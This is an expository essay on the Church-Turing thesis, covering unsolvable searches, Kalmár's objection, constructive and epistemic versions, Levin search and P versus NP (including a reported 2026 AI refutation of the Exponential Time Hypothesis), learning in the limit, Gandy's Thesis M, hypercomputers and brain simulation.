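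McCarthy pointed out that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined. Sometimes people have a satisfactory answer but no way of deciding whether they could improve on it in a reasonable time. Finding the shortest program that prints a given text is similar. It's easy to confirm that a program prints the text, but to confirm that it's the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that are still running.

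### When there is no solution

The same search never ends on x² = 3y² + 2. A person can see that this equation has no whole-number solution, because a square number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3 and the right-hand side always leaves 2. The machine only tries pairs, and McCarthy wrote that it "will never know enough to give up" when no solution exists.

We could build the argument about remainders into the machine, and it would stop on this equation and many others. But no such improvement is enough for all problems, because no Turing machine stops on exactly those problems that have no solution. This is true even for equations in whole numbers, since in 1970 the Russian mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no machine can decide, for every such equation with any number of unknowns, whether it has a solution.

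### Adding a hunt for proofs

The logician László Kalmár, whose argument against the thesis came up earlier, wanted to add proofs of that kind to the search. His function g is not computable. For each p, it gives the smallest y for which a certain computable function f(p, y) is 0, or 0 if there is no such y. In his method, a person looking for g(p) tries each y in turn while also looking for a proof that f(p, y) is never 0.

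If all the proofs came from one fixed system of axioms, a machine could do both jobs by alternating between them. It would find every value of g if the system proved every true statement of the form "no y works for p" and no false ones. Since g is not computable, any system that proves no false statements of this form must miss some true ones. Kalmár therefore allowed any correct argument, whether or not it belonged to "some fixed postulate system" (quoted in Anand's *Is there a duality in the classical acceptance of non-constructive, foundational, concepts*). If this procedure counts as effective and the thesis is true, then for some p no y works, but no correct argument could ever show it.

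Kalmár thought this was very strange, and it leads to something that looks like a paradox. If some y worked for this p, a calculation would find it and settle the question. Nothing can settle the question, so no y works, which seems to settle it. But this reasoning needs the premise that nothing can settle the question for p, and nobody could establish that premise for a particular p without thereby proving that no y works for it. The thesis would imply only that there is such a p, not which number it is, so there is no contradiction.

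Kalmár did not claim to have refuted the thesis. On the first page of his 1959 paper, reproduced in *Kalmár László* (Ádám and Dömösi 1986), he explains that nobody can prove or disprove it in the exact mathematical sense, because only one of the two notions it equates has a mathematical definition. His motive was partly philosophical. In a lecture to the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in May 1956, he complained that some writers, including Post, had drawn conclusions bordering on agnosticism from the existence of unsolvable problems (Kalmár 1957, *Az ún. megoldhatatlan matematikai problémákra vonatkozó kutatások alapjául szolgáló Church-féle hipotézisről*). He wanted to find out in what sense those problems were unsolvable.

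Szabó (2017), in *Kalmár's Argument Against the Plausibility of Church's Thesis*, counts Kalmár's paper among the few written against the thesis. Elliott Mendelson rejected the argument, partly because it goes outside any standard formal system. The objection is awkward for him because he later held that an informal argument can be a perfectly good proof. His own account of an algorithm, which Anand quotes, gives a better reply. On that account, an algorithm "does not require ingenuity", and how to apply it is settled in advance. Trying y = 0, 1, 2 and so on fits this description, but looking for proofs by any correct means does not.

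The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who has argued against the thesis, made much the same criticism. Kalmár offers infinitely many methods, one for each input, but the thesis is about a single method that works for every input. If separate methods were enough, every function would be calculable, and Kalmár avoids this result only by requiring a proof that each answer is right.

Kalmár knew that he was departing from the usual meaning of "effectively calculable", and he was not alone. Boker and Dershowitz cite a report that the logician Alfred Tarski called a problem "decidable" if there was a series of different solutions for its different cases. They reply that the thesis does not limit what people may achieve in this way. In a June 1937 letter to the logician Józef Pepis, quoted in *The Church Turing Kleene Thesis*, Church wrote that finding an effectively calculable function that is not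 recursive would mean discovering "an utterly new principle of logic". Kalmár expected mathematicians to keep finding new kinds of argument, but he did not show how to turn any of them into a method that someone could follow by rule.

### Constructive versions of the thesis

Classical mathematicians accept that every input has an output even if nobody has a way of finding it. Constructive mathematicians, such as the intuitionists who followed the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, say "there is a y" only when they have a way of finding one. For them, a proof that every x has a suitable y already contains a method for getting from x to y. Some go further and assume that this method is always a program. They call this principle Church's thesis too, and Smith writes it, following the philosopher Leon Horsten, as

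∀x∃y A(x, y) → ∃e∀x∃m∃n [T(e, x, m) ∧ U(m, n) ∧ A(x, n)]

The sign ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and ∧ means "and". T(e, x, m) means that the number m encodes a complete record of program e's calculation on input x, and U(m, n) means that this record ends with the output n. In words, if every x has a y related to it by A, then a single program finds such a y for every x.

If there is a test for A, even classical mathematicians can accept the principle, because McCarthy's search is a program that finds a y for each x. For example, every number x has a prime larger than it, and a machine finds one by testing x + 1, x + 2 and so on. The principle goes further only for relations with no test. Let A(x, y) mean that either y is 1 and program x stops, or y is 0 and program x never stops. In classical logic every program either stops or never stops, so every x has a y. The principle would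 then imply that some program computes the halting function, which is impossible.

Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore give up part of classical logic. Constructive mathematicians have already done so, since they don't assert that every program either stops or never stops unless they have a way of telling which. If Heyting arithmetic, their theory of the whole numbers, is consistent, it remains consistent when we add either the principle or the classical law that every statement is either true or false. It becomes inconsistent if we add both.

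Many intuitionists think the principle is too strong. Horsten argued that this is no objection to Church's thesis, because the principle does not really capture the thesis. He still saw some weak evidence for the thesis in a theorem he credited to the Dutch logician Anne Troelstra. The theorem uses a standard translation of arithmetic statements, which replaces "there is" with the weaker "it is not the case that there is no". If Heyting arithmetic with the principle added can prove a statement's translation, then classical Peano arithmetic can prove the statement itself, so in this sense the principle yields no new classical theorems.

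Horsten took Troelstra's theorem about a constructive principle as a sign that Church's thesis, too, proves nothing that couldn't be proved without it. Mathematicians assume this whenever they describe a method informally and appeal to the thesis instead of writing out the program. Smith points out that this assumption is equivalent to the thesis itself, because if a calculable function had no program, an appeal to the thesis would falsely prove that it had one. So for Horsten to be right, Troelstra's theorem would have to be evidence that the thesis is true. But if the theorem had failed, mathematicians would have blamed the constructive principle, which even intuitionists distrust, and kept their confidence in Church's thesis. Smith therefore doesn't see how the theorem's success can support the thesis, and he seems to be right.

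Horsten also considered a version in epistemic arithmetic, Stewart Shapiro's theory, which keeps classical logic and adds a sign □, meaning roughly "people can know that" or "people can prove informally that". The condition ∀x∃y A(x, y) becomes □∀x∃y□A(x, y), and the conclusion stays the same. In words, if people can know that every x has a y they can know is right for it, then a program finds such a y for each x. This version does not conflict with classical logic in the way the constructive principle does, because if a program never stops, nothing guarantees that people can know that 0 is the right output for it.

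Kalmár found it hard to believe that any value of g could be forever beyond people's reach. The epistemic version's condition requires that each value be knowable and that people be able to know this. If Kalmár had proved that every value is knowable, he would have refuted the epistemic version, since no program computes g. He only said that an unknowable value was implausible.

Smith thinks the epistemic version has very little merit and calls it an exercise in "pretend precision". He doubts that □ makes sense when applied to an expression such as A(x, y), whose variables don't name particular numbers. What people can know about a number may depend on how they refer to it. For example, anyone can know that g(p) is the value of g for the input p, even if nobody can tell whether that value is 0. The formula is useful only if it means that people can know the value written as a numeral, and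 □ alone doesn't specify that.

### The cost of searching

McCarthy also complained that his search was far too slow, comparing it to looking for a proof of a conjecture by checking all possible English essays in some order. If we change the 7 in the first equation to 61, the smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. Anyone can check this in a few minutes by long multiplication. The interleaved search would reach it after about 2 × 10¹⁸ pairs, which would take 63 years at a billion pairs a second. The Indian mathematician Bhaskara solved this equation by hand in 1150.

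McCarthy thought a property is useful mainly when it lets us list only the things that have it, without looking at the others. In this example, y determines x, so the machine can try each value of y and check whether 61y² + 1 is a square. That takes only 226 million checks, or less than a second at the same speed.

This shortcut depends on knowing something about the equation, and McCarthy wanted a general method. He suggested searching through programs instead of answers. Each program would take the problem as input and propose a solution, and the test would check the proposal. He would try simple programs and combinations of them early. But he saw that none of these methods had a "concept of partial success", so the machine would not detect when it was getting close to a solution.

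He also showed that no machine can be the fastest on every problem. For example, no machine can solve the equation with 61 faster than one that always guesses 1,766,319,049, though that machine is useless in general. In a 1982 commentary, McCarthy recalled that the approach had not seemed promising even at the time, because it worked backwards from the test and used no other facts about the problem. He had spent most of that summer on methods that did use such facts, but could not make them definite enough.

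In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a search through programs that is, in a sense, as fast as possible. It runs in phases. In phase i, each program whose code is l bits long gets 2^(i−l) steps, which include testing whatever it prints. No program's code is the beginning of another's, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps in total. If a 20-bit program can find a solution, and running it and testing its answer takes 1,000 steps, the search succeeds by phase 30, when the program gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps. The whole search takes at most about two billion steps.

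Levin's search is slower than any given program by at most a constant factor, apart from the overhead of switching between programs. This is consistent with McCarthy's point about lucky guesses, because a program that prints a long number must be long, and the factor grows with the program's length. For a program of 1,000 bits, the factor is about 10³⁰¹, so Levin's search, though optimal in theory, is unusable in practice.

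### Does quick checking mean quick finding?

Church's thesis deliberately allows an effective method to take any finite number of steps. Computer scientists who care about efficiency usually ask whether a machine can do a task in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Boker and Dershowitz distinguish Church's thesis from an "extended" thesis, according to which a Turing machine can match any effective method with at most a polynomial slowdown. This stronger claim could be false even if Church's thesis is true.

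P versus NP is McCarthy's question with a limit on time. P is the class of yes/no questions that a machine can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of those for which every "yes" has a short solution that a machine can check in polynomial time. The problem is whether the two classes are the same. A standard example is whether any row of a formula's truth table makes the formula true. Checking one row is easy. But a formula with 100 letters has about 10³⁰ rows, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that finds such a row whenever one exists.

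Every question in NP is decidable, because only finitely many possible solutions need checking and a machine can try them all. So neither answer to P versus NP would affect Church's thesis. If P = NP, some program finds a suitable row in polynomial time, and Levin's search also does so for every formula that has one, although its constant factor might make it useless in practice. Levin's search is already known, but nobody knows whether it runs in polynomial time on these formulas.

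Until October 2026 many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the truth-table question for formulas made by joining brackets with "and", where each bracket joins at most three letters or negated letters with "or". The hypothesis was that, for some fixed number b greater than 1, every method needs at least about bⁿ steps on some 3-SAT formulas with n letters. Around 2020, the best known methods took roughly 1.31ⁿ steps.

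OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, and the company released the work on 26 October 2026, The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the work came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any b greater than 1, however close to 1, the algorithm takes fewer than bⁿ steps once n is large enough.

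The problem may still be hard. A method that took 2^√n steps would also refute the hypothesis, but it would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 letters, and its running time would eventually exceed any fixed power of n. The refutation mainly affects theorems that assumed the hypothesis or its stronger version, SETH, which is therefore also false. For example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved in 2015 that if SETH is true, no method can be much faster than the textbook one at finding the smallest number of edits that turn one string into another. Their proof is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to think that a faster method is impossible.

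The hypothesis implied that P ≠ NP, so researchers have lost one possible way to prove it, but it might still be true. The question was still open at the start of December 2026 (Quanta Magazine, *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*, December 2026). After a run of AI results in the field, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in a 25 November blog post that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close. Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it, and does not expect to live to see a proof by a person or a machine.

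## What follows from the fact that every finite task is computable?

A machine that searches for an answer needs a test for when to stop. If a task has only finitely many inputs, the machine needs no test, because someone can build all the answers into it beforehand.

### Answers in a table

Suppose the inputs are the four texts aa, ab, ba and bb, and someone tosses a coin for each one to decide whether its correct output is 1 or 0. The tosses give 1 for aa, 0 for ab, 1 for ba and 1 for bb. The following Turing machine, which starts on the first letter in the state "start", gives the correct output for all four.

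| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | a | blank | right | began with a |
| start | b | blank | right | began with b |
| began with a | a | 1 | none | stop |
| began with a | b | 0 | none | stop |
| began with b | a | 1 | none | stop |
| began with b | b | 1 | none | stop |

The same lookup method works for any finite list of inputs. The machine needs a state for each way an input can begin, plus some states for printing longer outputs. Since there are finitely many inputs and every input and output is a finite string, the machine's table is finite. So every finite task is computable, wherever its correct outputs come from, including coin tosses, a judge's moods and a thousand values of the halting function.

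*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) describes how Calude, Dinneen and Shu determined which programs of up to 84 binary digits ever stop on one particular universal machine. A program could store all their answers in a table. But as Svozil says of finite tables in general, a pattern in the stored answers does not justify extrapolation, so the table would not help with a program of 85 digits.

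Tables also get big quickly. Suppose the task is to say whether a person would approve of a text of exactly 100 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space. There are 27¹⁰⁰ such texts, so the table needs about 10¹⁴³ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The task is still computable, because the definition puts no limit on the size of a machine's table.

Sometimes a few rules can replace a huge table. The machine that adds 1 in binary has six rules, while a table of its answers for numbers of up to 100 binary digits would have about 10³⁰ entries. Most tables can't be shortened this way. If every verdict on the texts is yes or no, we can write the table as a string of N = 27¹⁰⁰ binary digits, and there are 2ᴺ possible tables. Fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than ten digits shorter than that string, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a program that saves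 more than ten digits. Human verdicts are presumably more orderly than a typical table, but the proof that they are computable doesn't depend on this.

### A program that nobody can identify

To show that a function is computable, we only have to show that a program for it exists. A standard textbook example is the function whose value for n is 1 if the decimal expansion of π contains at least n sevens in a row, and 0 if it doesn't. This function has infinitely many inputs, so the table argument doesn't apply.

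The function that gives 1 if the decimal expansion of π contains n sevens in a row, and 0 otherwise, is computable. If π contains runs of sevens of every length, the value is always 1, and a machine that prints 1 for every input computes the function. Otherwise there is a longest run, of k sevens, and a machine that prints 1 when n is at most k and 0 when n is greater computes it. One of these machines is right, but nobody knows which.

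Calculating more digits of π can only rule machines out. Zach (2005), in *Intuitionists need new examples*, mentions that ten sevens in a row begin at digit 22,869,046,249, which eliminates every machine that switches to 0 before n = 11. Calculation could never confirm any of the remaining machines, since a longer run might always turn up later. Many mathematicians expect runs of every length to occur, as they almost certainly would if the digits were random, but this has not been proved.

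The argument works because a run of ten sevens contains a run of nine, so the values can switch from 1 to 0 at most once. If we ask about runs of exactly n sevens, with some other digit on each side, the values could in principle switch back and forth in any pattern. That question is semi-decidable, since a machine can look for such a run and stop when it finds one, but the argument doesn't show that it is decidable.

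Intuitionists would reject the proof for runs of at least n sevens, because nobody knows how to tell which case holds. Zach's title refers to examples of this kind from Brouwer and his student Arend Heyting, who asked whether the sequence 0123456789 occurs in π. It does, starting at the 17,387,594,880th digit.

In the classical sense, a function can be computable long before anyone can show that it is. Church's function about the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ was already computable when he wrote about it in 1936, though nobody could prove which program computed it until the 1990s.

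### Everything people write

Megill and Melvin (2014), in *Computability and Human Symbolic Output*, use the fact that finite sets are decidable to argue that machines can produce anything people can write. They number the minutes in which at least one person has written something in a system of symbols, such as a language, a branch of mathematics or musical notation. However long history goes on, each minute has a finite number, so at any moment only finitely many such minutes have passed. Writing takes time, so people have written only finitely many strings. A machine can therefore store the complete list, print it, and decide whether any given string has ever been written by comparing it with each entry.

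They then extend the claim to everything people *could* write. This set is almost certainly infinite, since a person could write "1 + 1 = 2", "2 + 1 = 3" and so on without end. But anyone who claimed to have a string that no machine could print would have to write it down, which would put it on the finite list of strings people actually write, and a machine can print that list. Any string that people could write but never will could have been on the list, so a machine could print it too.

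Megill and Melvin think the fact that every finite task is computable undermines the claim by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that people can recognise mathematical truths no machine could. They think it also refutes the objection that machines lack creativity, because novels and musical scores are strings of symbols. They conclude that an expert system, a program that reasons like a human expert in one field, could in principle match Carl Friedrich Gauss "theorem for theorem". They don't claim that Turing machines equal the human mind, since some thoughts may not be expressible in symbols.

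A machine can print any text a person can write, and showing this requires no premise about human history. For any string of 500 symbols, there is a machine with 500 states that prints them one after another, whether the string is a proof by Gauss or random letters.

The argument about possible strings is less consistent about what its list contains. At first the list contains everything written up to a given moment, which is finite. Later it contains everything people will ever write, which may be infinite if history never ends, as Megill and Melvin allow. Suppose people toss a coin every day forever and write down the number of the day with the result. On any day, the diary so far is finite and therefore decidable. But with probability one, no machine can compute the infinite sequence of tosses, so none can decide which entries appear in the whole diary.

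The more serious problem is that having a machine for each text does not give us one machine that produces the right text for each input. The halting function's only values are 0 and 1, and a machine can be built to print either one, yet no machine computes the function. If Megill and Melvin's reasoning showed that machines can match human experts, it would also show that they can match an imaginary expert who always knows whether a program halts.

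Lucas and Penrose can make a similar reply. Their claim is about telling which statements are true, and a machine that prints every possible string in turn does not do that, because it prints each true statement along with its negation. A machine could store and print all of Gauss's theorems, but only if someone had supplied them. It would not help with a question that Gauss never considered, and an expert is useful mainly for new questions.

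The same distinction applies to the companion paper, *On some properties of humanly known and humanly knowable mathematics* (Megill, Melvin and Beal, 2014), which argues that the mathematical truths people know at any moment form a finite set, which therefore has axioms, and that by Gödel's theorem known mathematics must be either inconsistent or incomplete. A finite list leaves out most truths, and by Gödel's theorem, if the listed statements are consistent and include enough arithmetic, some truths don't follow from them either. Neither point shows whether one program could find the theorems that people will add next.

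A defender of Megill and Melvin could rely on the table argument instead. People live for a limited time and can only read texts up to a certain length, so a table of the answers an expert would give to every question up to that length is finite. A machine with that table would give the right output for every input, including questions nobody has asked yet. The argument is correct, but someone would have to fill in the table. If eight billion people each judged one 100-character text a second for a century, they would fill in about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ of the 10¹⁴³ entries.

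### Learning from examples

A program can't work out the remaining entries of an arbitrary table from the ones people have supplied. For any text that people have not yet judged, the tables that agree with all the verdicts so far come in pairs that differ only in their entry for that text, which is yes in one and no in the other. So exactly half of the tables that fit the examples have yes for that text, no matter how many examples there are. A justified guess therefore requires an assumption about what kind of table it is.

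The mathematician E. Mark Gold defined learning from examples for functions with infinitely many inputs. The learner is a program that receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on of a function f, one at a time, and after each value names a program as its current guess for f. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the same program and that program computes f. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, a survey of the field that grew out of this idea, call this learning in the limit. The standard is generous because the learner may take any finite time over each guess, may be wrong any finite number of times, and need not detect when it has succeeded.

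Gold proved that no learner succeeds on every computable function. Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, credits the result to Gold's 1965 paper "Limiting recursion". Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, instead cite Gold's better-known 1967 paper on language learning.

The proof builds a function that makes the learner change its guess forever. Suppose a learner succeeds on every computable function. Say it has seen the values 0, 1, 1, and its guess is program p. The values could continue with 0s forever or with 1s forever. Both functions are computable, and p can't compute both, so on at least one the learner must eventually give up p. We run the learner on both continuations, adding one more value to each in turn, until its guess changes on one of them. We keep the values that made it change and start again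 from there with the new guess. Repeating this forever produces an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, which is computable because a program can carry out this procedure. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often on this sequence, so it fails on a computable function, contrary to the assumption.

A learner that only tries to predict the next value, without naming a program, has the same trouble. Svozil constructs a sequence that defeats a given program by making each value the opposite of what the program predicts. Suppose a program predicts whichever of 0 and 1 has come up more often so far, and predicts 0 when they are tied. It starts by predicting 0, so the first value is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second value is 0, which ties the counts again. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the program is wrong every time, although any person would spot the pattern. A program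 that looked for alternation would do well on this sequence but fail on some other one.

Zeugmann and Zilles prove that no learner succeeds on all computable functions even if Gold's standard is relaxed to let the learner switch between different programs forever, as long as all but finitely many of its guesses are correct. Balbach (2020), in *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check much of this theory, including that some collections of computable functions cannot be learned under the relaxed standard.

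Every computable function has a program, but Gold's theorem shows that no single learner can find a correct program for every such function from its values. Each computable function can still be learned individually, because a learner that always outputs the same correct program for it succeeds.

Learning becomes possible if we know enough about the function in advance. Suppose a machine can list programs for all the functions under consideration, and every program on the list always stops. The learner can then name the first program that agrees with all the values so far. Each wrong program before the first correct one eventually disagrees with some value, which rules it out for good, so the learner settles on a correct program. This works for the primitive recursive functions. It fails for the class of all computable functions because any list a machine can make that covers all of them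 also includes programs that run forever on some inputs, and the learner could get stuck waiting for one of those.

Papazov and Flammarion show that information about time removes this obstacle. One learner can identify every function that a machine can compute in polynomial time, though it may need more than exponentially many steps. A single learner can also identify every computable function if each example comes with a rough upper limit on the number of steps a Turing machine took to produce the value, because the learner can reject a program that runs far past the limit instead of waiting forever for it to finish.

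## Does the thesis set limits on machines and brains?

The learners and programs that failed in the earlier proofs are all Turing machines. Church's thesis extends their limits to people who calculate by rule. But a physical machine might do things that no person with pencil and paper can, and a brain does much besides calculating by rule. Extending the limits to machines or brains takes further claims, which writers often present as if they were Church's thesis.

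### Thesis M

In 1980, Robin Gandy distinguished Church's thesis from what he called Thesis M, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can calculate.

The proof that no Turing machine computes the halting function does not establish Thesis M. The proof assumes that a Turing machine H computes the function, builds a second machine D out of H, and runs D on its own code. D has a code only because it is a Turing machine. If H is instead some other device that gives the right answer about every Turing machine, then D contains that device and is not a Turing machine either. H does not have to give the right answer about D, so there is no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this correction to the computer scientist Christopher Langton, who wrote in 1989 that Turing had proved that nobody can specify a machine that solves the halting problem.

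In 1980 the AI pioneer Allen Newell described Church's thesis as the claim that there is a most general kind of machine. His evidence was that the definitions by Turing, Church, Post, Markov and others all lead to the same functions. But those definitions describe what a person can do by rule, and a person can carry out every basic step in them with a pencil. Their agreement is good evidence that steps of this sort never lead to any further functions. It is not evidence about steps that no person can take, because none of the definitions includes one.

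Turing's analysis of human calculation doesn't cover all machines either. He assumed that a person writes one symbol at a time, and Gandy pointed out that a machine with many parts could print any number of symbols at once. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and all the cells update at the same time depending on their neighbours. The grid can be any size, so there is no limit on how many cells can change in one step. A Turing machine can still calculate the next grid by working through the cells one at a time, but we need a different argument from Turing's to show that it can do the same for machines in general.

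### What Church and Turing meant by "machine"

Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, thinks that the founders of the thesis did have machines in mind (*Alan Turing*, 2007). He starts from Church's 1937 review of Turing's paper, where Church called a sequence computable if someone could devise a machine that writes it out, provided the machine occupies a finite space and has working parts of finite size. Church mentioned the human calculator only as a particular case. Turing apparently never objected, and Church repeated the description in 1940, after supervising Turing's doctoral thesis. In a 1948 report, Turing moved freely between physical devices and people following rules, whom he called "paper machines". Hodges argues that by then Turing believed computable operations cover everything the mind does.

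Part of the dispute is about Turing's oracles. An oracle is an outside source of answers, computable or not, that a Turing machine may consult. Turing introduced the idea in a 1939 paper to study uncomputable problems in logic. Copeland has cited that paper as an inspiration for researchers who hope to build machines more powerful than Turing machines. Hodges (2002), in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, replies that Turing described the oracle only by saying that "it cannot be a machine", and never suggested building one.

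Copeland, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the thesis, answers that Turing often used "machine" to mean a Turing machine. In a 1947 lecture, Turing used "machine process" to mean one that the machines of his 1936 paper could carry out. Church's review was also inaccurate, since the 1936 paper set no condition on a machine's size or the space it occupies. Copeland finds no passage in which Church or Turing endorses Thesis M. In *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*, Shagrir says the dominant account is that the two were writing about human computers. Smith thinks Copeland clearly wins the argument with Hodges.

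Church's review is still good evidence that he saw no important difference between a calculating person and a finite machine. But he gave no argument for ignoring the difference, and Turing's argument was about a calculating person. Even if both men believed Thesis M, neither gave an argument for it. Hodges himself agrees with Copeland that nobody should assume without investigation that the physical world is computable.

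### Gandy's principles

Gandy tried to supply the missing argument for machines that are discrete, meaning that they move from one distinct state to the next, and deterministic, meaning that each state fixes what follows. He stated four principles, which in simplified form are:

1. One can describe every state of the device as a finite object built out of sets, and each state determines the next.
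2. There is a fixed limit on how deeply the parts of a state are nested inside one another.
3. Each state is put together from a limited number of kinds of basic parts, and the parts fit together in only one way.
4. What happens to a part in one step depends only on its immediate surroundings.

The fourth, which Gandy called the principle of local causation, has a physical basis. Nothing travels faster than light, so only things within a certain distance can affect a part during one step. If parts also have a minimum size, only a limited number of them fit within that distance.

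Gandy proved that whatever a device satisfying the four principles can calculate is computable. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell and its eight neighbours can be alive or dead in 2⁹ = 512 ways, so a table with 512 rows gives the cell's next state in every case. A Turing machine can store the table and apply it to each cell in turn. Similarly, the parts of any device that satisfies the principles have only finitely many kinds of immediate surroundings, so a finite table describes all the device's local changes, however many happen at once.

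The argument for Thesis M for discrete deterministic machines also needs the premise that all such machines satisfy the principles. Gandy called this premise Thesis P. It resembles the informal premises in the proofs of Church's thesis, except that it depends on physics. Gandy pointed out that Thesis M fails for some machines that obey Newton's mechanics, which allows perfectly rigid rods of any length and messengers that travel at any speed. He also excluded analogue machines, whose quantities vary continuously. Yuri Gurevich has since argued that some asynchronous algorithms, whose parts don't work in step, don't satisfy the principles either.

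### Infinitely many steps in two minutes

Some imaginary machines compute the halting function by fitting infinitely many steps into a limited time. An accelerating Turing machine has an ordinary table and tape, but each step takes half as long as the one before. If the first step takes one minute, the machine completes infinitely many steps within two minutes.

| Steps completed | Minutes taken |
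|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 1.998046875 |
| all of them | 2 |

After n steps, 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ minutes have passed, which is always less than two. The total time for all the steps, in minutes, is s = 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, and half of s is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is s − 1, so s = 2.

To compute the halting function, the machine first writes 0 on a square set aside for the answer. It then simulates the given program step by step, and if the program stops, it replaces the 0 with a 1. After two minutes, the square contains the correct value. Simulating the 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would therefore settle the conjecture in two minutes.

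An accelerating Turing machine can compute the halting function, although no ordinary Turing machine can. An ordinary Turing machine has to stop before anyone can read its answer. If the program being tested runs forever, the accelerating machine never stops either, but it completes infinitely many steps in a finite time, and someone can read the answer square afterwards. The answer is definite because the machine changes that square at most once after writing the initial 0. Copeland, in *Accelerating Turing Machines*, argues that such machines are not logically impossible. So Thesis M is false if "machine" includes every machine we can consistently describe.

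A real machine of this kind would run into physical limits. If the squares are a centimetre wide, by the 42nd step the machine has to cross one in less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, which is faster than light. Making the squares smaller and smaller avoids this only until they are smaller than atoms. Hodges thinks that "accelerating" badly understates what the machine would need, because there could be no limit on its speed. It could therefore also finish any other calculation in as short a time as anyone liked.

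Another proposal relies on unlimited precision. In a 1999 article in *Scientific American*, Copeland and Proudfoot described an oracle that stores an exact amount of electricity, such as the charge in a capacitor. If the digits of that amount listed the values of the halting function, a machine could read off the answers by measuring it. Hodges objects in *Machines and Oracles* that counting electric charges always gives a whole number, and that no continuous quantity of a real object has an exact value to infinitely many decimal places. A measurement to a million places would provide a million answers, which an ordinary machine could store in a table, so only the infinitely many remaining digits could make the number uncomputable.

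### A computer outside a black hole

Relativistic machines avoid unlimited speed. According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, clocks in different places can run at different rates, and in some arrangements the whole endless future of one object lies within a finite time for another. The mathematician István Németi and colleagues in Budapest have worked out the version that Copeland and Shagrir consider the most realistic:

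1. A computer on Earth receives a program and an input and begins to run the program. It will send a signal if the program stops.
2. An observer with a second computer writes 0 and travels towards a huge, slowly rotating black hole.
3. As the observer approaches the edge of the black hole, the clock on Earth runs faster and faster relative to the observer's, without limit.
4. If a signal arrives, the observer changes the 0 to 1. By a certain time on the observer's clock, any signal the Earth computer ever sends has arrived.

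The observer then has the right answer, and Németi argues that the observer could survive the black hole by taking a carefully chosen path. Both computers run at ordinary speed by their own clocks.

Németi's team describes this machine as consistent with accepted physics and suggests that people might one day build one. The machine is discrete and deterministic, so the encyclopedia counts it as a counterexample to Gandy's Thesis P. In Gandy's principles, each state comes from the one just before it, but by the end of the observer's wait, the Earth computer has gone through infinitely many states, with no last one.

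The Earth computer would have to run forever without breaking down, with unlimited energy and memory. Hodges cites Turing's 1948 estimate that random disturbances would almost certainly cause an error in a computer within a number of years written as 1 followed by about 10¹⁷ zeros. Hodges also asks how anyone could verify the device's answers. Someone can check an answer of 1 by running the program until it stops, but no amount of running can confirm an answer of 0. If nobody has a proof of a 0, people would have to rely on the physical theory behind the machine.

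### Can a computer simulate a brain?

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle finds it obvious that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations because, by Church's thesis, a computer can simulate anything that people can characterise precisely enough as a set of steps. He thinks a computer can simulate the brain in the same sense that it can simulate weather systems and the stock market, and he does not conclude that the brain is a computer.

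The encyclopedia uses the name "simulation thesis" for the general claim that a Turing machine can simulate any system that works in precisely described steps, or whose outputs depend on its inputs in a way that mathematics can describe. Some versions are false, because no Turing machine can compute the halting function, yet the function and an accelerating machine that computes it both have exact mathematical descriptions. Copeland calls the inference from Church's thesis to the simulation thesis the "Church-Turing fallacy".

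Searle's argument depends on what counts as a step. If every step is one that a person could carry out by rule, Church's thesis implies that a Turing machine can follow them all, but Searle has given no reason to think that one can break the brain's activity into such steps. If a step can be any precisely described physical change, Church's thesis does not apply to it.

Turing stated a premise that would close this gap. In a 1951 radio talk, he argued that a computer could imitate the brain if the brain's behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation". He added that nobody knew how to do such a calculation, and mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington's view that quantum mechanics makes it impossible even in theory. If a person could calculate a brain's behaviour by an effective method, to whatever accuracy matters, then by Church's thesis a Turing machine could too.

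The premise has some support. In 1950 Turing considered the objection that the nervous system is continuous, so a small error in the size of a nerve impulse could make a large difference later. He replied that a digital machine with a random element would behave in the same general way, even if it did not reproduce each particular response. A brain that needed infinitely precise impulses could hardly work amid the disturbances of a living body. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the premise. He believes the brain depends on an undiscovered law governing quantum measurement, whose effects no computable function can approximate. Church's thesis does not contradict him, though he could be wrong about the physics.

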